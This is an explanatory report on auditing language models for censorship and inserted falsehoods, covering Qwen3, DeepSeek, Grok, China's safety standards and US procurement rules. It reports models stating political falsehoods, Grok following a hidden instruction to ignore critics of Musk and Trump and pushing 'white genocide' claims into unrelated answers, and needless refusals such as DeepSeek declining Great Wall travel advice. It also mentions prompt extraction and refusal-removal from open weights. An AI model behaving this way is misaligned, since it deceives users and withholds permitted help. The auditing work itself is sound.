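# Auditing Released Language Models for Censorship and Falsehoods Inserted by Their Developers

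## What an audit for inserted falsehoods and censorship looks for

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that answers questions and writes text. Most users cannot see how a model's developer shaped it, so researchers and journalists test released models from outside. One kind of audit looks for topics on which a developer or a government has made an otherwise capable model refuse, evade or state falsehoods.

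Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example of what such an audit can find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked it 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in the Xinjiang region. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions, it replied that the Chinese government "has always been committed to protecting and promoting" them. More than a third of its answers contradicted at least one established fact, compared with about 4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers rated similar in general ability. Only about 6% of Qwen3-32B's answers were refusals. The researchers had picked the questions from a pool of 960 because Qwen3 did badly on them,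 so a third is not its error rate on Chinese politics in general. When they repeated a question, Qwen3-32B sometimes answered it correctly.

CBS News reported the same behaviour in October 2026. According to its article *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Qwen, which has over 3 billion downloads, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

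### Censorship, narrow falsehoods and what resembles them

A language model is censored if it refuses to discuss a topic, evades questions about it or omits information because its developer or a government wants it to. A narrow falsehood is a false claim about one specific subject from a model that is otherwise about as accurate as its peers. The two often occur together, but they require different evidence. To establish censorship, an auditor needs evidence of why the model responds as it does, which its answers alone can't provide. To establish a narrow falsehood, an auditor only needs to check the claim against the facts and compare the model's accuracy on other subjects with that of its peers.

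Researchers define censorship differently. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, count only restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. That definition would exclude restrictions a company adopts to protect itself. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) describe such a case in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, where Meta's chatbot departed from other models on questions about Meta, but the downloadable model underneath it did not. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, include vague answers and missing key terms. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only outright political refusals, not historical revisionism or selective omission.

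Counting refusals is easy, but by now it probably misses most of what matters. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often on political topics, while other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. (Some of them also criticise the government freely. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, so a model's country of origin settles nothing.)

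False answers come in several forms. Pan and Xu describe a Chinese model's reply that disputed the premise, stating that no official information identified the dissident Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another answer described Chinese internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. A third called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, "a Japanese scientist" known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

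The answer about the Japanese scientist might be an ordinary mistake, though. Language models invent details where their training text was thin, and Pan and Xu say that this, as well as blocking, can produce wholly wrong answers. Casademunt and colleagues published a good example of plain error. They used several techniques to make Qwen3-32B more forthcoming and asked how Liu Xiaobo's relatives had fared. One answer named his wife as Zhang Lili and another as Wang Jie, but she is Liu Xia. A censor would have no obvious reason to insert either name. Ordinary errors follow no consistent direction, so an auditor becomes suspicious when a run of errors on one subject all slant the same way.

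Out-of-date knowledge is an easier explanation to rule out. A model's training text ends on some date, so the model cannot report what happened afterwards, but that does not explain missing information about events in 1989. Pan and Xu also point out that newer Chinese models still differ from foreign ones.

General safety refusals are harder to distinguish from censorship because the two can look identical. Developers train models to decline requests for help with, say, weapons, and Casademunt and colleagues note that Qwen3's refusals on political topics resemble its refusals of harmful instructions. The difference is the subject of the request. In an example from Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues' *R1dacted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, declined to summarise events at Tiananmen Square. Its answer described the topic as "highly sensitive and politically complex" and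 mentioned no danger to anyone.

Broad political slant is also distinct from a narrow falsehood, and a model can have either without the other. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favourably each model portrayed them. The portrayals differed between models from different regions, and also among American models. A model can slant its descriptions of thousands of people slightly without stating anything false.

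### Five places where a topic can change

A model's weights are billions of numbers that determine which word, or piece of a word, comes next. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of each next piece of text with the real one and slightly adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. The first stage uses a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and produces a model that can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using a much smaller set of chosen examples and scores for better and worse answers. The developer may host the model and offer access through a website or programming interface, release the weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), or do both.

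There are five places where someone can change how a model treats a topic: the pretraining text, post-training, the system prompt, an external filter, and later retraining by someone other than the developer.

The text a model is first trained on can carry a government's line even if the developer does nothing to insert it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Some 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with that news. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training data, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles,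 its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintended.

Post-training is the more deliberate route, because the developer chooses the example answers and decides which answers score well. Casademunt and colleagues attribute Qwen3's behaviour to post-training.

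A system prompt consists of standing instructions that an operator puts before the user's question. The operator can rewrite it in a minute without changing the model's weights. It can change a model's answers on a topic without mentioning that topic. Ozerov added a system prompt stating only that the model was running inside a company in a given country, and some models were more favourable to China when that country was mainland China than when it was the United States.

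An external filter is separate software that reads questions or answers and blocks or replaces them, and users can sometimes see this happen. In AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), testers asked DeepSeek's website in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The model had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them when the text vanished from the screen. Censored Planet Lab, which studies internet censorship, recorded the Chinese chatbot Kimi returning an error whose code names a content filter, with an on-screen suggestion to change the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes such error refusals from canned refusals, which repeat the same sentence word for word. An error is good evidence of a filter, and better evidence than a canned refusal, because a model can also learn to repeat a fixed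 sentence in post-training.

Finally, anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and may get results they didn't expect. The American company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it described as "decensored". In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found ten clusters of topics that a compressed copy of R1-1776 (with weights rounded to save memory) refused and the uncompressed copy did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service was running the compressed version.

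### Departure, location and intent

Auditors need to answer three questions separately: whether the model's treatment of a topic differs from the facts or from that of other models, where in the system the difference arises, and whether anyone intended it.

Qwen3's answers clearly depart from the facts, but it is less clear which stage of training caused this. Casademunt and colleagues ran downloaded weights, which rules out a filter or system prompt on Alibaba's website and leaves the pretraining text and post-training. Qwen3's occasional correct answers prove that the model learned the facts, but a model pretrained on both state newspapers and foreign accounts might also alternate between the two versions. The better evidence for post-training is that a little extra training on general honesty, with no examples about the sensitive topics, made Qwen3 more truthful about them. A view absorbed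 from millions of documents would presumably be harder to change. This is an inference from behaviour, and nobody outside Alibaba has the training records that would confirm it.

With DeepSeek-R1, a tester could easily get the location wrong. Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared its answers with those of a reference panel, a set of other models facing the same questions. Through DeepSeek's own website, R1 departed from the panel on sensitive Chinese topics. The copy on Amazon's cloud service did not, and on American political topics the two copies were nearly indistinguishable. Someone who had tried only the website would have been right about the departure and could have blamed the weights for something the website added. (The panel was mostly Western, and Naseh and colleagues report censorship in R1 itself, so the clean result on Amazon does not clear the weights either.)

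Intent is even harder to establish. China's rules for public AI services give Alibaba an obvious motive. *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to output a statement that it had to "follow specific guidelines" to keep an answer about China's reputation positive. But a model's account of its own instructions is generated text like any other, and may be made up. Pan and Xu think regulation is a likely cause of the differences they measured, though they state that their comparison does not establish a cause.

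Departures can also spread to companies that never wanted them, because developers often train on answers written by other developers' models. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, the American chip maker, lists data generated with Chinese models among the post-training material for one of its own models. To test their method, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude, an American model. The Llama model drifted further from the panel on Chinese topics when DeepSeek's share of the mixture was larger, and the drift was detectable after a single pass through the data. If such a model were released, an auditor would find a real departure in its weights but could still be wrong about who had wanted it.

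### What an auditor can get at

How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends mostly on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels, of which these matter most here:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only (black-box) | Ask anything; compare the answers with the facts and with other models | Whether the weights, a system prompt or a filter produced an answer |
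| Weights (white-box) | Run the model without the company's filters, look inside it, retrain it | What the hosted service adds; why the developer trained it as it did |
| Training data and internal records (outside-the-box) | Trace a departure to particular documents, example answers or decisions | Anything the company did not record or hand over |

Between questions and full weights lie grey-box arrangements, in which a company reveals some internal numbers, such as the probability of each next word.

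Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should demand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for questions-only access as the minimum, because the answers show how the system behaves in practice, and warns that broader access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that there are too many possible questions to cover, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. For censorship, the access needed depends largely on what the audit is trying to establish. Questions alone can show a departure, and they are the only way to test what users of a closed service actually receive. But they provide almost no evidence of intent. The natural evidence for that is the developer's internal records, which outsiders rarely see. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of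 no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond questions and limited documentation such as a model card (a developer's summary of its model).

People can't read a model's weights directly, so white-box work mostly studies activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A feature is a direction in those numbers (a particular pattern of some going up and others down) that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. Refusal is one such feature, and hobbyists remove it from open-weight models and publish the results as "uncensored". A model that has stopped refusing can still slant what it says, as the title *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* suggests. Steering means adding or removing a feature while the model runs to see how its answers change.

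Audits also produce far more text than people can read, so most now use a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers. In the Qwen3 study, the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It decided whether each answer was a refusal, scored the rest from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked them against a list of facts. Models also produced the list. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, and a fact had to recur at least three times and pass a check by a second model. An error shared by these models could therefore end up on the list as a fact. Arbabi and Kerschbaum describe other weaknesses of judges. Their scores can change from run to run or with the wording of the instructions, and they may favour answers from related models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum keep the judge off the reference panel for that reason.

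### Lawful choices and undisclosed topics

A departure is not necessarily wrongdoing, because companies must obey the law where they operate and every developer has to choose which data to train a model on and which answers to reward. American developers have had problems too. Waight and colleagues recall that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot Grok towards a specific political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept that a provider's choices may reflect legitimate legal, cultural or organisational constraints, but they want the effects to be visible so that people can debate them.

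At present, users seldom learn which topics are affected. People can usually tell when a website is blocked, but a chatbot, as Pan and Xu observe, usually gives some kind of reply, perhaps an apology or a wrong answer. The people who most need the information are the least able to tell that anything is missing. The problem can also affect questions that aren't political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

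## Rules, leaked instructions and company statements

Documents can sometimes provide evidence of intent that a model's answers can't. A regulation may order companies to suppress a kind of content, and a leaked system prompt may contain the sentence that suppressed it. But a regulation doesn't show how a company trained a particular model, and a company explaining an embarrassing instruction has a strong incentive to play down the role of whoever wanted it.

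### China's rules and the register

China has the most explicit rules. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer AI services to the public there have had to follow the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under Article 4, providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans obscenity, the promotion of terrorism and false information, and calls for providers to make generated content more accurate. On most subjects a company can meet all of these demands at once, but an accurate answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would presumably violate the ban on harming the nation's image.

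Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Further training changes the model's weights, so the drafters were thinking of the model itself as well as the website.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision in the Measures on publishing model weights. As written, they would therefore let Alibaba offer a censored Qwen in mainland China and release a less censored one for download. The downloadable Qwen3 nevertheless produced falsehoods about Xinjiang. A likely explanation is that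 training one model for both purposes is cheaper than training two, but this is a guess about Alibaba's reasons.

Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asian affairs, reports that AI services must complete this filing before public launch, and that 611 services and 306 apps had done so as of November 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, counted 1,245 services and 955 apps by the end of October 2026 in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

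The two totals differ because an app that only calls an already filed model goes through a lighter registration with a local office. Apps already on the market should display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. An auditor can use the number to identify which model to test and as evidence that the underlying model has been through the official process.

The regulator also polices products after launch. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reported in July that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. These totals are some evidence that the rules are enforced, but they don't measure political censorship, because the campaign targeted disorder in AI applications generally.

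### The standard behind the register

The Measures are vague about what counts as compliance, and a technical standard fills in the numbers. A national standards committee known as TC260 wrote the earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003. It tells providers to assess their service against its requirements and submit the report when they file. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The main numbers are the same in both:

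| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library, updated weekly | 10,000 keywords | None; the provider uses it for filtering and testing |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | At most 5% refused |
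| Training data, checked by hand | Sample of 4,000 items | At least 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" information |

Both versions list 31 risks. Nine are risks of discrimination, five of commercial misconduct such as copyright infringement, seven of harm to other people's rights, and two of unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The remaining eight are violations of "socialist core values". Three of these are plainly political: subverting state power, endangering national security or the national image, and separatism or damage to national unity. The other five cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits.

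Most of the list would look familiar in an American company's safety policy. But *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concludes that political censorship is the standard's main concern. The keyword quotas give that reading some support, since a provider needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks, against 100 for each kind of discrimination. Neither version names Tiananmen, Xinjiang or any other forbidden subject, so an auditor can't cite the standard as proof that a company had to suppress a particular fact. The companies hold the lists that do name subjects, and nobody has published them. CEIAS thinks they most likely include top leaders and events like Tiananmen.

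### What a Chinese safety assessment certifies

The standard's procedure is itself an audit, with question banks, random samples, pass marks and a written report. Unlike in the other audits in this field, a model passes it partly by censoring.

Under TC260's 2024 version, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 and checks the model's answers for any of the 31 risks in three ways: human review, keyword matching and classification software. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks and counts refusals. If the provider does the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The report then goes to the regulator. A signed report that a model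 refuses 95% of a list of questions, with the list attached, would be about the most direct evidence of intent possible.

How much political censorship does a pass imply? A rough calculation is possible. The bank of questions to refuse needs at least 20 questions for each of 17 risks, so a company doing the minimum would have 60 questions on the three plainly political ones, out of 500. A random sample of 300 would contain about 36 of them. The model may answer 15 of the 300 and still pass. A model that answered every political question would therefore almost certainly fail, while one that answered 15 of the 36 and refused everything else would get through. A pass is thus good evidence that a model refuses some political requests and weak evidence about any particular topic. (The company may also have filled its political quota with crude requests for subversive slogans, which many foreign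 models might decline too.)

The questions a model should *not* refuse are more revealing. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question about China. The model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image. These requirements favor fluent official answers over refusals, and Ozerov found that pattern in most recent Chinese models. The requirements may not be the cause, since developers who want foreign customers have their own reasons to reduce refusals. The limit on refusals is also easy to get around because, as CEIAS points out, companies most likely write these questions themselves. A model can pass the test by answering harmless ones and still refuse reasonable questions that touch a sensitive subject.

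The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which both versions of the standard define as the model's direct output before any other processing. To meet it, a company has to change what the model itself produces, by training or perhaps by a system prompt. An external filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user doesn't count. The 2025 standard suggests keeping a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and fine-tuning on examples that annotators have labelled for safety.

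The rules also cover pretraining text. Before collecting from a website or other source, a provider must sample it, and must exclude it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The 2024 version also barred the use of any information that China's internet rules block, and required providers to check what users type in every conversation to steer the model towards "positive" content. Neither clause appears in the requirements of the 2025 version. For models that run on a phone, the 2025 version requires a keyword check of the generated text on the device itself, with updates whenever the phone connects, so someone testing such a phone offline could still be seeing filtered output. Three of the services that the Cyberspace Administration of China added in September and October 2026 were on-device services.

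The legal force of these standards is not entirely clear. In the 2025 version, the 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". CEIAS considers the standards more than advisory because approval depends on them. The translators of the English text, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

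The documents show that the big developers knew the rules. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both versions of the standard, and DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the second. If an auditor finds that Qwen or DeepSeek models avoid the subjects the standard covers, ignorance of the rules is not a plausible explanation. But the standard doesn't show how any given false answer arose.

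### Grok's system prompts

The best-documented cases outside China concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Here the evidence is the instruction itself.

In February 2025, a week after the release of Grok 3, a user of Musk's social network X asked the model who spreads the most disinformation there, and told it to print all its instructions. According to eWeek, its list included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this one. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. The employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin wrote that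 Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out.

The instruction's wording and its place in the system are certain, and its purpose is clear from the text. It is less certain who wanted the censorship. If Babuschkin's account is right, an employee did and the company did not, but the public has little other evidence.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training, after the line was removed. It cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. When someone asked for transparency about those other controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point". A less suspicious explanation is that Grok searches the web before answering, and search results change from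 month to month.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted and that the South African government rejects. Grok brought it up in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

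Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report that Newsday (2025) carried, that a chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked. Before xAI had explained anything, she inferred that someone had "hard-coded" the response and had made a mistake that caused it to appear far too often. xAI then confirmed the substance of her inference, saying that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process.

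This is a rare case in which outsiders inferred a deliberate change from answers alone and the company then confirmed it. They could do so because the change was clumsy and affected answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, Grok's answers would have seemed merely opinionated, and users might have attributed that to its training text or its searches of X. Auditors who rely on scandals will therefore learn mostly about instructions that misfire.

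xAI did not name the employee involved in the May episode or give a motive. A text that circulated as the temporary prompt came from Grok itself, so it is no stronger as evidence than the February printout was before Babuschkin confirmed it. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, but xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

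### Published prompts

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It has been more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the American non-profit's comparison of AI companies, found that xAI regularly released the full text, while Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier models.

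Publishing a chatbot's prompt lets users argue about its wording. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July on complaints about a new instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased. Users could quote the sentence they objected to, which users of most chatbots can't do.

But the prompt a company publishes may differ from the one its system is running. Later that month Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a prompt containing the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for that sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would prevent forgotten updates, though outsiders would still have to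 trust that the automatic copy was complete.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh of the candidates that chatbots recommend in American elections. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 contests. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 cases out of 30, so its preference seems to depend heavily on what it finds online. The researchers also noticed that some requests to Grok contained additional instructions that the user couldn't see. Hidden text can be innocent (many services insert the date), and xAI's public collection includes some text that it adds to developers' requests. Still, auditors who use Grok's programming interface can't assume that the model receives only their words.

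### Election blocks in India

During India's general election in spring 2024, the technology site TechCrunch found that Meta AI, which Meta was then testing in the country, would not answer questions about candidates and other politicians. It sent users to the Election Commission's website instead. Meta confirmed that it was restricting certain election-related keywords, and dropped the block after the vote. It is unclear how much the government had to do with the block. Google had announced similar limits for its Gemini chatbot in March, and described them as a precaution.

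The block was almost certainly deliberate and outside the model's weights, since it worked on keywords and users saw the same redirection each time. It involved no falsehood, because users learned that the chatbot would not help and where to look instead. The companies' reasons are less clear. Earlier that March, after a Gemini answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi angered ministers, India's technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users. It withdrew the permission requirement two weeks later. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect official pressure, but a company might also have blocked these questions because it feared its chatbot would get election facts wrong. Neither the ministry's advisory nor Meta's confirmation shows which explanation is right.

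### Procurement rules in the United States

The United States has tried to influence language models through government purchasing rather than licensing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be ideologically neutral. The order's main example of an ideology that distorts answers is diversity, equity and inclusion, and one of its examples of such distortion is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

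The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can therefore comply by disclosing, for instance, its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. An instruction like the one given to Grok in February 2025 would breach the principle if the vendor hid it, but might be acceptable if published.

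The White House budget office turned this into contract terms in December 2025. Its guidance requires agencies to obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more if needed, such as how the vendor trained the model and tested it for bias. The office gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies to match.

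Defenders regard this as an ordinary condition of sale. They argue that a government shouldn't pay for models that put an agenda ahead of accuracy, and that the order leaves private customers free to buy what they like. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the order censorship in August 2025. It argued that large government contracts can push companies to build in biases they would otherwise have avoided, and that these biases then reach everyone who uses the same models. The main issue is who decides what counts as ideological. The disclosure rules would be useful under any administration, but the power to cancel a contract over a model's "dogma" gives an official influence over its answers that a disclosure rule alone would not.

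The federal government has since looked beyond procurement. According to Merits & Tree, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, issued a draft policy statement in July 2026 on the manipulation of AI systems' output.

None of these American documents shows that a company altered a model to win a contract. An auditor could compare a vendor's models from before and after the order, but it would still be hard to tell whether any changes came from government pressure or the company's own choices. The vendors' disclosures might help, but they go to the agency that buys the model, so outsiders can use them only if someone publishes them.

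## Asking many models the same sensitive questions

Most auditors have no leaked prompt or signed assessment to work from, so they start by asking several models the same questions and looking for topics on which one model answers differently from the others. This doesn't require the developer's permission, and it works on closed services as well as downloaded weights.

### Building a survey

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu chose subjects that the Chinese government had demonstrably suppressed, rather than relying on their own sense of what is sensitive. They drew on events that earlier researchers had caught censors deleting from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia articles that the government had blocked one by one before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. They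 put the resulting 145 questions to every model in the same words. Wording can matter a good deal. For example, a model might respond differently if a question called Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" instead of an artist.

Thirty of the questions served as controls. They cover subjects that people in China are allowed to discuss or on which the official view is well known, and none is about a dissident or an act of repression. Pan and Xu used their own judgment to choose them, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, carried information on them. If a model refused the controls as often as the other questions, the cause would probably be excessive caution or weak ability rather than censorship.

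Each model received the questions in 100 separate conversations, in random order. (Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, got fewer.) Repetition is necessary because models' responses are partly random. If a model refuses a question 30% of the time, a test of five runs will miss the refusals about one time in six, while a test of 100 runs will almost never miss them.

Pan and Xu then scored refusal, length and accuracy. They counted a short reply containing a phrase like "sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, and measured length in characters. They classed an answer as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct one, so an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

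### What Pan and Xu found

The Chinese models tested were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. The foreign models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" Llama 2 in 2023, and GPT-4o in 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model exceeded 2.8%. These averages include the 30 control questions. If DeepSeek refused none of those, its refusal rate on the other 115 questions was about 45%.

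DeepSeek was also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan's rate of about 8% was within the foreign models' range, but it was the most evasive model in the study and refused most questions, so it had fewer chances to get them wrong. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have rated it as normal. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals.

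The Chinese models refused far less on the controls, and the gap with the foreign models shrank. Pan and Xu take this as evidence that weaker technology, different customers or different training text cannot explain the whole gap. The argument is convincing for technology and customers but weaker for training text, because they had confirmed that information about the control subjects was available on the Chinese internet, while censors had deleted much of what people wrote about the others. A model whose training text merely contained little about the suppressed subjects would show the same pattern. The scoring would count its "I do not know" answers as refusals, since that is one of the refusal phrases.

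The comparison between languages partly answers this. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

The timing of the releases is also weak evidence that regulation increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules for AI services took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models released afterwards. But this is one model, and they say its academic origins might explain the difference instead. They state that their study is observational, so it does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

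They also queried the models through programming interfaces, which can miss what ordinary users see. On Ernie Bot's website, for example, some questions brought up a suggestion to change the subject, and the previous conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so their refusal rates are not a guide to how a Chinese model behaves in late 2026. Other auditors still use the questions.

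### The US government's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. It covered ability, cost and security as well as politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

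CAISI used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* explains the scoring most clearly. It defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. For example, if a question about Xinjiang had four talking points and the answer repeated one, it would score 25%.

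Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports figures for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. So the "four times" gap is between fairly small percentages. Ticong presents these figures as shares of responses, but under NIST's definition a score of 12% would mean that answers repeated about one in eight of the listed points. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights, so a filter on the company's website can't explain the results.

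The method can catch fluent answers that repeat the official line, which a count of refusals would miss. But a refusal repeats no talking points, so under this definition a model could presumably improve its score by refusing more.

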